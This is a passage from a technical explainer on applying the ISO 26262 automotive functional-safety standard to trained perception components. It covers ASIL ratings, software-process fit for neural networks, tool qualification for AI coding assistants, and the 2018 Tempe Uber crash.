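| Hardware requirement | The brake controller shall detect a corrupted command within 0.2 s. | The camera interface shall detect a frozen image within 0.1 s. |
| Software requirement on the detector | The detector shall report a non-existent pedestrian in four consecutive images at most once in 10,000 hours of driving. | In at least 95% of approaches, the detector shall report an upright pedestrian in four consecutive images, starting no closer than 40 m. |

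The hardware requirements come from known ways that parts fail. Skoglund and colleagues list the standard's typical sensor faults: a signal can go out of range, shift by a constant amount, oscillate or stick at a plausible value. A frozen camera image is a stuck signal. They applied the same list to their learned battery estimator, which they treated as a sensor. A pedestrian detector can show similar symptoms, such as placing every pedestrian half a metre too far left.

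The requirement on false detections is defined over runs of images because false detections, like misses, can cluster. At 20 images a second, SMIRK's limit of 0.1% would allow 72 images with false detections an hour. If these errors were independent, four in a row would occur about once in 14 million hours. If they came in runs of 20, because a shadow kept causing false detections, there would be between three and four runs an hour, and only the radar check would stop the car from braking each time.

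The two requirements on the detector also conflict. If the controller waited for two images instead of four, it would gain 0.1 seconds, or about 2 metres, to brake for a real pedestrian, but it would also brake more often when no pedestrian is there. The ASILs do not specify how to balance the two errors, so the team must decide.

Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the safety goal it comes from, or the highest ASIL if it serves several goals. The detector has to meet requirements from both goals, so the team must develop it to ASIL C unless they split the ASIL between redundant, independent parts. The number of requirements grows quickly as the team refines the goals. In a study of a generic lane-centring system, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (2018) derived 47 functional safety requirements from 5 safety goals, before any technical detail.

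### When nobody is watching the road

Without a driver, the controllability rating for a missed pedestrian changes from C2 to C3 and the sum rises from 8 to 9, so ASIL B becomes ASIL C. If the driverless car works in a town centre, where pedestrians cross its path on almost every trip, exposure rises to E4 and the result is ASIL D. The detector may be the same in all three cases. The rating for unwanted braking does not change, because it was already based on the assumption that nobody could prevent the collision.

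Schildbach expects the controllability rating to rise generally to C3 from automation level 3 upwards. Level 3, on the usual scale from 0 to 5, is the first at which the driver may stop watching the road while the system is active. Becker and colleagues found that city buses with human drivers scored worse than cars on severity and exposure, because they carry standing passengers and work among many pedestrians and cyclists, but that the trained driver improved controllability enough to offset most of this. They warn that this offset may disappear at levels 4 and 5.

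A driverless car also needs a different safe state. An emergency brake that finds a fault in itself can switch off and warn the driver, who is then in the same position as the driver of a car without one, but a driverless car at 70 km/h cannot simply switch off its perception. Schildbach criticised the first edition for assuming that a function is safe once it is off, and expected the second edition to treat availability as a safety property. For the detector, this could mean an extra requirement to keep working at lower quality until the car has stopped.

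The meaning of controllability is less clear when there is no driver. The definition includes other people at risk, so a pedestrian's ability to jump aside still counts. Khastgir and colleagues wrote rating rules for a driverless pod that used its speed, its braking ability, the distance to the obstacle and the time to collision. Those rules mostly measure what the vehicle can do, even though the vehicle is what has failed. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) gives developers a complete worked example for an unsupervised vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder of a motorway.

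### Numerical targets for hardware

ISO 26262 does set numerical targets for electronic hardware, and they depend on the ASIL:

| ASIL | Rate of random failures that violate a safety goal | Single-point fault metric | Latent fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No target | No target | No target |
| B (recommended) | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | At least 90% | At least 60% |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | At least 97% | At least 80% |
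| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | At least 99% | At least 90% |

Engineers usually express the failure rate in FIT, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. The target for ASIL D is 10 FIT. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year, a part that just meets this target will violate its safety goal about four times a year across the fleet. At 100 FIT, the limit for ASIL B and C, that rises to about 40 times a year. Schildbach considers these rates too high for the public to accept in automated vehicles, but adds that finished systems usually do much better than the targets.

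The other two columns concern hardware design. A single-point fault violates a safety goal on its own because no safety mechanism covers it. The single-point fault metric is the share of the total failure rate that does not come from such faults or from faults that a safety mechanism fails to catch. If the electronics of an ASIL D function have a total failure rate of 500 FIT, at most 5 FIT may come from these two kinds of fault. A latent fault, such as a defect in a backup circuit, does no harm at first and stays unnoticed. Of the remaining 495 FIT, at most 10%, or about 50 FIT, may come from latent faults.

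All these figures apply to random hardware faults, such as a memory cell that fails with age, and engineers can estimate how often these happen from experience with similar parts. Software does not wear out, and a programming error is a systematic fault, which produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions return. *SISSA* (2024) notes that, according to ISO 26262, probabilistic methods usually struggle to quantify such failures. The standard therefore sets no permitted failure rate for new software. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) summarises the standard's principle that developers who work with enough rigour reduce the remaining risk from software to an acceptable level, without having to measure an error rate.

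As an exception, a developer can reuse a component without repeating the full development process if its field record is good enough, but a newly trained network has no such record. Schildbach gives the limits on observed incidents for this exception as 1 FIT for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B and 1,000 for A.

### Why an ASIL is not an accuracy target

The single-point fault metric targets in ISO 26262's hardware table (90%, 97% and 99%) describe how well a design protects against broken electronics. People who come to the standard from machine learning sometimes mistake an ASIL for a required accuracy, because these percentages look like scores on a test set. But a detector could miss a third of all pedestrians while running on hardware that meets every ASIL D target.

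It is equally wrong to apply the failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour directly to a network. Manufacturers also couldn't verify that rate by testing. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur less often, a test fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without an error, equivalent to one car driving continuously for more than 34,000 years. A label such as "ASIL C" describes how rigorously the team developed the detector and does not measure how many pedestrians it finds.

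Numbers can still be useful for trained components. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues for giving them probabilistic targets. It starts from a target for the complete safety function and uses fault tree analysis, which traces how failures of parts combine, to work out how much each part may contribute. The detector's limit of one false run in 10,000 hours could have come from this method, if the team tolerated one unwanted full braking in a million hours and the radar wrongly confirmed one false run in a hundred.

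That calculation is valid only if the one-in-a-hundred figure holds in real traffic. A metal sign that confuses both the camera and the radar would make the calculation invalid. The starting figure of a million hours is also the team's own judgement. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences* acknowledges that achievable targets may be much weaker than those IEC 61508 sets for safety functions. In that case, it says developers should also show that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable.

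### How far experts agree

The ASIL determines how much work follows, so it matters whether two teams would give the same hazard the same rating. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with three groups of four people who had experience in automotive functional safety. In each of four rounds, the groups rated the same two events involving a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h: the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist, and the pod braking without reason. The researchers mixed the groups after the first and third rounds.

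In the first round, the three groups gave each event three different ASILs. In the second, two groups rated the collision with a pedestrian ASIL C and the third rated it QM. The developers would have had to apply much of the standard under the ASIL C rating, but none of its ASIL requirements under the QM rating.

The researchers then handed out rules for severity and controllability. In the third round, the groups again gave three different ASILs for each event. In the fourth, all three agreed on ASIL A for unwanted braking, but their ratings for the collision still differed by up to two grades. The agreement on ASIL A was partly a coincidence, because differences on the other scales offset the groups' different severity ratings. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the exposure ratings varied widely.

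Twelve people and two events are a small sample. The groups had 25 minutes a round and little information about the pod, and a real project would spend far longer. But most of the participants were specialists, and several of their disagreements came from different assumptions about details the scales don't specify, such as the type of collision. A written list of the assumptions behind each rating would at least let a reviewer see why two teams differ.

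*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher agreement, using 3,000 hazard ratings collected from industrial projects. Two safety engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. They had trained together on the definitions and difficult cases, and they were checking existing ratings of a single malfunction, unintended drive force, which is easier than rating an unfamiliar vehicle from scratch. The shared training and narrow subject probably explain much of the difference from the pod workshop.

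### Hazard analysis drafted by language models

A full hazard analysis can involve hundreds of driving situations, so engineers have tried using language models for some of the work. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) divided the analysis into separate steps to automate it. Wu and colleagues ran a larger test on their 3,000 cases. They gave nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a description of each situation and asked for the hazardous event, the people at risk, the ratings and a safety goal.

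The models identified the people at risk well but rated the hazards poorly. For the ASIL, the best model reached a macro-F1 score of 0.261. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives each ASIL equal weight, so a model cannot score well by always choosing the most common one. Controllability was the hardest scale, with a best score of 0.216. A few simple rules, such as rating every collision with a pedestrian S3, beat 13 of the 18 model-prompt combinations on controllability and 5 on the ASIL.

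In one case, a car is slowing down from 40 km/h while a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated controllability C1, because the driver has room to react, which led to ASIL B. The model rated it C3, which led to ASIL D. Overrating a hazard wastes money, but underrating it is more dangerous, because a hazard rated QM gets no safety goal. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the models wrongly assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases that should have received an ASIL. When Wu and colleagues also asked them to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41%.

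Wu and colleagues conclude that current models suit hazard exploration and documentation better than risk assessment. Their results only partly support this conclusion. Another language model graded the written answers, and its marks correlated well with those of human experts. No model scored above 0.2 out of 1 for how well its description of the hazardous event matched the experts' chain of cause and effect. The models often left out details an engineer needs to rate controllability, such as a downhill road or the distance to the car in front. A model's draft can remind a team of a situation it had forgotten, but the team still has to describe the event properly and rate it.

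## How much of ISO 26262's software process fits a trained model

Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers the work from software requirements to tested software. In the emergency brake example, it applies to both the hand-written controller and the trained pedestrian detector. The team has to develop both to ASIL C.

### The V-model and its method tables

Part 6 arranges the work in a V. Down the left side, the team writes the software safety requirements, designs the architecture, and then designs and codes each unit, the smallest piece of software it can test separately. Up the right side, it tests the units, joins them and tests the complete software. An assessor can trace a braking requirement to the code and back.

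In the method tables for these steps, "++" means highly recommended, "+" means recommended and "o" means no recommendation. Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), a team must apply every method graded "++" or "+" in a list numbered 1, 2, 3, but it can substitute another method if it explains why the substitute meets the requirement. Entries marked 1a, 1b, 1c are alternatives, and the team must choose a suitable combination and justify it. A team may leave a requirement unmet if its reasons pass an evaluation under Part 2.

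A trained component doesn't fail Part 6 just because a listed method doesn't apply to it. The developer has to find a replacement and justify it, and a neural network can need many replacements.

### Three duties and a weight matrix

A neural network does most of its work in layers. A simple layer computes

y = max(0, Wx + b),

where x is the list of numbers coming in, W is a table of weights called a weight matrix, b is a list of offsets, and max turns negative results into zero. With 256 numbers coming in and 128 going out, W contains 32,768 weights. Training sets all of them, and a pedestrian detector has many layers.

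Part 6 requires the team to show, through traceability, that each unit fulfils its safety requirements. The controller must wait for detections in four consecutive images and a matching radar echo. A reviewer can find the counter that counts to four and the comparison with the radar, and can ask which requirement any other line serves. For the detector, a reviewer can trace the limits on missed pedestrians and false detections to the network as a whole, its training data and its test results, but not to particular weights. The same weights influence both kinds of error, so the team must test for false detections again if it retrains the network to miss fewer pedestrians. Salay and colleagues add that training can produce a different network from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

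The 2011 edition lists ten design principles for coding, such as one entry and one exit point per function, no recursion and no unconditional jumps. The program that runs a network can follow all ten, because it consists mainly of loops that multiply and add. But it would still follow them with random weights, which would make the detector useless. The rules help prevent errors in the loops, so they are worth following, but they don't apply to what the network has learned.

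Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercise. Statement coverage is the share of statements the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes they reach. The strictest of the three, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. If the controller brakes only when both the camera and the radar report an obstacle, three tests are enough: one where both do, one where only the camera does, and one where only the radar does.

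Processing one image executes almost every statement in the program that runs a network, so statement coverage is close to 100% after a single test. But the network's decisions are made in its arithmetic, not in the program's branches. In a layer with 128 outputs, each output can be zero or positive, which allows up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 3 × 10³⁸, more than any test set could cover.

Salay and Czarnecki suggest two of the substitutes researchers have proposed, neuron coverage and an adapted form of the condition measure. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons, here the layer's individual outputs, that at least one test image activates. Two images could activate all 128 between them and leave almost every combination untested. In ordinary code, a tester can also work out from an untested branch which case is missing, such as one where only the radar reports an obstacle. An inactive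 neuron usually has no known meaning, so the tester doesn't know what kind of image to look for.

### What the two Salay studies found

Both studies examined Part 6 of the first edition of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011). Of the 75 software techniques that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki counted, 34 concern single units and the rest concern the architecture. The researchers assumed that programmers would write the architecture and that only individual units would be trained models. They then sorted the unit-level techniques by how well each fits a trained model.

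Some techniques apply unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box, as boundary-value testing does. Fault injection also works, since a tester can break a network's connections or alter its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, reviewers go through the code step by step, which they cannot do with a network nobody can read. About 40% of the techniques (roughly 14 of the 34) do not apply at all. A typical example is the ban on using one variable name for several things.

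About 40% of the techniques were inapplicable at each level of recommendation in the standard. Many highly recommended techniques were applicable, but most of them belonged to the lower ASILs, so they help least with the most dangerous functions.

*Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2019) reports the 2017 paper's result more favourably, saying that 70% of the highly recommended techniques are applicable or adaptable. The 2017 paper itself found that about 40% were not, which leaves about 60%. Radlak and colleagues also point out that the analysis did not cover how well the remaining techniques catch faults peculiar to machine learning. Counting techniques also gives a rule on variable names the same weight as formal verification.

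Salay and Czarnecki went through Part 6 again in 2018, clause by clause. They counted 83 methods, apparently because they included eight topics for coding guidelines that the first count had left out. Their assessment of the 34 unit-level methods was as follows:

| Group of methods | Number | Fit with a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for unit design | 4 | Developers already use all four |
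| Design and coding principles | 10 | Poor, because they assume a programming language |
| Verification of design and code | 8 | Mostly usable, but many need a model that people can interpret |
| Types of unit test | 5 | Four usable, some with limits or changes; comparison of model and code not applicable |
| Ways to derive test cases | 4 | Usable if at least a partial specification exists |
| Structural coverage measures | 3 | Need substitutes |

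Even these judgements are open to dispute. Salay and Czarnecki reject back-to-back testing, which compares a design model with the code made from it. Radlak and colleagues consider it important for neural networks, because the version that runs in the car can differ from the trained one. Using it this way is sensible, since a conversion error could introduce faults into a network that had passed every earlier test.

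The 2018 study also estimated how much depends on having a specification and on being able to interpret the model. For each ASIL a, it calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m) R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a),

adding up over all methods m of one type. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method still works and 0 if it doesn't. If a table had one highly recommended method that failed and one recommended method that worked, the score would be 1/3. Averaged over the four ASILs, a model that people can interpret but that has no specification scores 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A model with a specification that nobody can interpret scores 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

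A pedestrian detector usually lacks both a complete specification and an interpretable model. Salay and Czarnecki give no score for that case, but it cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. They therefore tried to recover as much specification and interpretability as possible.

### Adapting the clauses

Their most restrictive proposal would forbid machine learning wherever an ordinary program could implement the safety requirement acceptably. For example, a program can use radar or laser measurements to detect any obstacle within 10 metres, while recognising a pedestrian is hard to specify completely. Since every pedestrian is an obstacle, a car that only has to avoid people could rely on the program. But the program may also detect a drifting plastic bag as an obstacle, and full emergency braking for it could cause a rear-end collision.

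Where machine learning is necessary, the team would write the strongest partial specification it can, together with requirements on the data. One useful form is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the answer:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I.

Here F is the classifier and g is the change to the image, such as shifting it one pixel to the right or adding snow. The statement also covers images that nobody has collected, but tests can only sample them. Somebody has to decide how much snow makes a pedestrian invisible.

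Verbal rules are harder to use. Salay and Czarnecki suggest that a standing object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian. But to apply this rule, the software must recognise a leg, which is no easier to specify than a pedestrian. They therefore accept less conventional specifications, such as jointed wire-frame models of the body, even though developers also train these partly from examples.

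They would also require the team to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case. Each feature the model relies on would need a causal connection to the model's output. Average image brightness would not qualify, even if it correlated with the presence of pedestrians in the training data.

Testing would become more demanding. Part 6 requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki conclude that developers must carefully assess every failure on the test set, at every ASIL. A detector that just meets its 95% requirement in 1,000 test approaches leaves 50 failures to examine. A programmer could correct such errors in conventional code, but retraining a model may not remove them without causing others. Under the proposal, developers would also examine why the model passed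 its tests, because a detector that recognises people by the pavement behind them could pass many tests and then fail when someone stands in the middle of the road.

Radlak and colleagues object that adapting Part 6 alone starts too late. If the team first considers the networks at the software stage, the car may lack the computing hardware to run two independent ones. Radlak and colleagues therefore assign machine-learning tasks to ISO 26262's existing work products from the item definition onwards. Their illustration is a lane-keeping system with two supposedly diverse networks. The safety analysis shows that the networks have similar designs and the same training data, so both could make the same mistake. Another analysis shows that someone produced the second set of lane markings by shifting the first set by a constant distance. Radlak and colleagues did not validate their scheme on a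 real project, but the illustration shows how an ordinary ISO 26262 analysis could expose a fault in the data.

The current edition of Part 6 dates from December 2018. Its foreword lists new guidance on model-based development, fault tolerance and software tools among the main changes, but nothing on machine learning. ISO confirmed the edition in 2024 and has since marked it for revision. The main document addressing the gap that both studies described is now ISO/PAS 8800. The studies' percentages are based on the withdrawn edition and on the machine learning of 2017 and 2018, though a rule about variable names still does not fit a weight matrix.

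### When one network does all the driving

Both Salay studies assume that engineers design the architecture and use a trained model for one component. In end-to-end learning, one network replaces the whole architecture. The 2017 paper cites a network by Bojarski and colleagues that computed steering commands from raw sensor data, with no separate software for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage this approach.

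Salay and colleagues' main reason is that Part 6 depends on a stable division of the software into units that people can understand and test separately. Researchers may find parts of an end-to-end network that respond to lane markings, but retraining on slightly different data can rearrange them, so an assessor could not rely on an analysis of an earlier version. They also cite a theoretical result that end-to-end learning sometimes needs exponentially more training data than a system with a programmed architecture.

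Supporters of end-to-end learning can reply that dividing the system into components by hand loses information. For example, a detector that passes the planning software only a box around each pedestrian leaves out the turn of the head that suggests someone is about to cross. Salay and colleagues also acknowledge that the difference between the two designs is partly one of degree, since a single trained component can be complex enough to raise the same problems.

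*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, breaks the safety argument into parts when the software itself cannot be broken down. It builds on Assurance 2.0, a method in which developers break a safety claim into smaller claims, attach evidence to each and record "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false. To find the smaller claims, the framework uses a scheme from factory quality control that covers people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. The researchers apply the framework to an end-to-end driving system in a case study.

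With such a structure, an assessor can examine a claim about the training data or the test method without knowing what any part of the network does. This answers the complaint that an end-to-end system has no separate parts to assess. But the claim that the car brakes for pedestrians still needs evidence from the complete driving system, on the road or in simulation, because there is no detector to test separately. That makes rare failures harder to find and trace to a cause. The framework is an academic proposal, so it doesn't show whether assessors would accept such an argument from a manufacturer.

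A developer could also train the network to explain its decisions in words. Salay and Czarnecki warn that some explanations are only justifications, learned accounts of how a person might defend the decision. A justification can be convincing even if it has nothing to do with why the network made the decision. They accept an explanation as a basis for assurance only if it describes the network's actual reasoning.

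The objection is therefore strong as a reading of Part 6, which contains very little that an end-to-end developer can use. It is weaker as a general verdict on safety, because whether the car is dangerous depends on how it drives and on what else can stop it, including any conventional safeguards around the network.

### Requiring the purpose of a technique

Salay and colleagues suggest that the standard should specify the purpose and required maturity of a technique rather than the technique itself. For example, the rule on variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide a bug. ISO 26262 could require "accepted clarity increasing" techniques instead, and developers of trained models could then look for one that suits neural networks. This would also help programmers who use functional or logic languages, since the current tables favour languages such as C.

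The Salay proposal would build the purpose of each requirement into the requirement itself. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 partly does this, since its clauses begin with objectives and its tables allow justified substitutes. But each developer still has to write its own justification and persuade its own assessor.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, first appeared in April 2020, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites a 2023 edition. Radlak and colleagues explain that it lists the topics a developer must address in a safety case. It recommends no particular technology and sets no pass/fail criteria for performance. Such standards are called goal-based because they leave the developer to choose the methods and argue that those methods are good enough.

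Suppose an assessor wants to know whether reviewers can understand the detector. Under a method table, the developer shows that it followed the listed rules or justified a substitute. Under the Salay proposal, the developer shows that it used an accepted way of making models clearer. Under a goal-based standard, the developer might argue that reviewers understand the model well enough, or that its other evidence makes this understanding unnecessary.

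Prescriptive tables have advantages. A car maker can put them in a supplier's contract, two auditors will usually agree on whether a team measured branch coverage, and a small company doesn't have to invent its own safety method. They also make it harder for a developer to justify skipping tedious work. Radlak and colleagues add that the industry has used ISO 26262's terms and work products since 2011, and that a separate standard for machine learning could contradict the existing ones.

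The argument for goal-based standards is that a table can list only techniques its committee already knew. A developer can complete every entry and still have a detector that misses people, because no entry covers what the network learned. A goal-based standard requires the developer to explain why the product is safe, and it still works when the technology changes. But a skilled writer can make poor evidence look persuasive, so much depends on the assessor. Recording defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) helps, provided someone other than the developer looks for them.

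The choice depends largely on whether accepted techniques exist. Salay and Czarnecki found that most good practice in machine learning had not yet reached consensus. Where that is still true, a clause requiring "accepted" techniques refers to nothing, and the developer must argue from its own evidence anyway. It therefore makes sense to keep the tables for the emergency brake's controller and the program that runs its network, and to use an explicit argument for the weights. UL 4600 allows this combination, since it encourages conformance with ISO 26262.

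### Bought-in components and pretrained models

Teams usually build a detector by taking a pretrained model, a network that someone else has trained on a large general collection of images, and adapting it with their own data (fine-tuning). ISO 26262 offers several ways to reuse existing components, all designed for conventional parts.

Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a component as a "safety element out of context", before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and conditions it has assumed, and the customer checks them against the actual vehicle. A detector supplier might assume an upright pedestrian, daylight and a camera 1.3 metres above the road. A lorry maker that mounts the camera at 2.5 metres would have to show that the detector still works or ask for a new version. This arrangement suits a detector that a supplier has developed under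 ISO 26262 from the start, but not a general image model whose developer never assumed any safety requirements.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 contains a clause on qualifying existing software components. The developer writes a specification and verifies the component against it. This is manageable for a library that calculates square roots. A pretrained model lacks such a specification, so the developer has to write one first, which is difficult for perception. Fine-tuning then changes the weights, so evidence about the original model no longer applies to the one in the car.

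A separate clause, on the "proven in use" argument, covers the exception for components with a good field record. Showing that a component meets the ASIL C limit of 10 FIT takes about 300 million hours without an incident. A component already installed in a million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in nine months.

The record would still be hard to use. The clause requires an analysis of any modifications, and a manufacturer that retrains its detector every few months would struggle to show that the old record applies to the new weights. Many misses would also go unreported, because a driver who brakes in time never learns that the detector detected nothing. Millions of hours of use on an unrelated task, such as sorting photographs, would count for very little, however well the model performed.

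### Tools and AI coding assistants

A team can also use a pretrained model only during development, without installing it in the car. In the lane-keeping example by Radlak and colleagues, a pretrained network marks the lanes in the training images and people correct its mistakes. Used this way, the network is a development tool, like a compiler, and Part 8 requires the team to decide how far to trust the tool. itemis' *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*, a software vendor's guide, explains that this decision depends on whether an error in the tool could introduce a fault into the product or hide an existing one, and on how likely the team is to notice the error.

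The answers determine a tool confidence level (TCL). According to Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?*, another vendor's guide, a tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, either because it cannot affect safety or because existing checks are very likely to catch its errors. At TCL2 and TCL3, the risk of an unnoticed error is higher, and the team must qualify the tool, for example by testing it or by evaluating how its maker developed it. Compilers can introduce bugs that are hard to find by testing the output, and coding rules offer no protection against them, according to slides from LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project.

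An AI assistant that writes code for the brake controller can introduce a fault, so its tool confidence level (TCL) depends on the checks that follow. If engineers review, analyse and test every line as Part 6 requires, they may be able to justify TCL1. The justification weakens if reviewers skim code that looks tidy, or if the same assistant also writes the tests. An assistant that misreads "four consecutive images" as "four images" may repeat the mistake in the test, which the faulty code will then pass.

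The method tables fit code written by an AI assistant much better than they fit a trained detector, because the assistant produces ordinary code that reviewers can trace to requirements and measure for coverage. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) checked C++ code from several models against the 2008 edition of MISRA C++, a widely used set of coding rules. An automatic analyser found 13 violations in DeepSeek's code and 67 in Meta AI's. Newer models may do better, but the comparison shows that existing tools can find this kind of error in AI-written code too.

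Following coding rules doesn't make a function correct. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) combined automatic code analysis with simulation in a case study of adaptive cruise control, and the generated functions kept safe distances even in emergencies. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one well-understood function with precise requirements. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) has the more modest aim of reducing human reviewers' work. It proposes automatic sanity checks and uses them to compare six models.

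Qualifying the assistant itself would be difficult. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that each new version of a tool needs requalification, which is slow and expensive, while language models change quickly. The same prompt can also produce different code on different days. The consultancy LHP recommends treating the whole AI workflow as the tool and recording which model and prompt produced each result. LHP sells such advice, but the records would at least let a team find all the code from a model later found to be faulty.

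*Generation and Verification* (2026) describes a pilot at AUMOVIO, a car parts supplier, of an assistant that can write and check C and C++ code. Developers used the checking function most, often on code they had written themselves, and did not fully trust the assistant's output despite its good scores. Their caution is reasonable, because a checking tool can miss faults. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains, for a conventional verification tool, that a missed fault can end up in the product, while a false alarm only wastes time. An assistant used only as an extra check can do little harm, but a team that drops its established analyser because the assistant finds nothing wrong needs evidence of how many faults the assistant misses.

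## Harm without a malfunction and the testing it calls for

Reviews, coding rules and tool checks help keep faults out of a car's software. But a car with no such fault can still hit a pedestrian because its detector did not recognise her. Critics of ISO 26262 cite this possibility to argue that functional safety alone cannot cover perception.

### The argument from incomplete specification

The argument has four steps:

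1. ISO 26262 protects people from malfunctions and assumes that a function is safe when it works as intended.
2. A malfunction is a departure from the intended function, so engineers need a complete specification of the function to recognise every malfunction.
3. Nobody can write a complete specification for a task such as "recognise a pedestrian".
4. A trained detector can therefore overlook a person and cause harm without departing from anything in its specification.

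The standards support the claim about ISO 26262's scope. The ISO committee writes in the introduction to ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". Salay and colleagues quote ISO 26262's 2011 definition of a hazard, which covers only harm "caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item".

The meaning of "malfunction" can be disputed because ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or unintended behaviour, with respect to the design intent, which can be read in two ways. If the design intent is the written specification, a car that overlooks a pedestrian malfunctions only if a requirement covers that pedestrian. If it is what the designers wanted, overlooking any pedestrian is a malfunction, because they wanted the car to avoid hitting people.

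*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) uses the broader meaning of "malfunction". It treats five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor generalisation and physically implausible outputs, as sources of malfunction and applies the ISO 26262 hazard analysis to each. The weaknesses then have ratings and safety goals, so a team following ISO 26262 cannot simply ignore them. But the goal for poor generalisation is to detect objects reliably in driving scenarios the network has never seen, and no finite set of tests could settle whether a detector meets it.

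The claim that nobody can completely specify a pedestrian depends on how people use such words. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, only 81% of their labels matched. People probably agree more often about pedestrians, but whoever labels street scenes still has to decide how to label a child in a pushchair, a man on a scooter or a reflection in a shop window.

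### Partial and system-level specifications

Shahbeigi and Hawkins accept that a complete specification is impractical. They recommend that developers write a partial one and use software to monitor the component while the vehicle is driving. They add that deciding how much specification is enough is hard.

Partial specifications work better against false detections than against misses. A height limit lets the software discard an impossible detection, but a missed pedestrian leaves no detection to check. An invariant requiring that a person still be detected after the image shifts by a pixel can reveal an error if the detector misses her in only one of the two images, but not if it misses her in both.

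Another reply is to write the requirement for the whole vehicle. A requirement such as "the car shall not hit a pedestrian whom it could have avoided" needs no definition of a pedestrian in pixels, and after a collision investigators can usually decide whether the car met it. Any avoidable collision with a pedestrian then violates the requirement. But the team cannot use it to predict, before release, which people the detector will miss.

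Even with a perfect definition of a pedestrian, harm could occur while the detector meets its own requirements. In the emergency brake example, the detector must report a pedestrian in time in at least 95% of approaches, so a fatal miss in one of the remaining 5% would not violate that requirement. Trained components always make some errors, so their requirements have to allow for them. Whatever the team calls such a miss, it has to find the conditions that cause misses and show that harmful misses are rare enough.

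### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and lit, and the car was travelling at about 70 km/h. Its driving system, which combined radar, cameras and lidar (a laser scanner), reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

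| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
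| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, though partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was walking across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

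When the system finally detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if that would prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the system's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed to under 30 km/h, if the brakes had reached full force at once.

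The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. The contributing causes included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to guard against operators trusting the automation too much. In 2017, Salay and colleagues had recommended widening ISO 26262's definition of a hazard to include this kind of complacency, which can cause harm without any malfunction.

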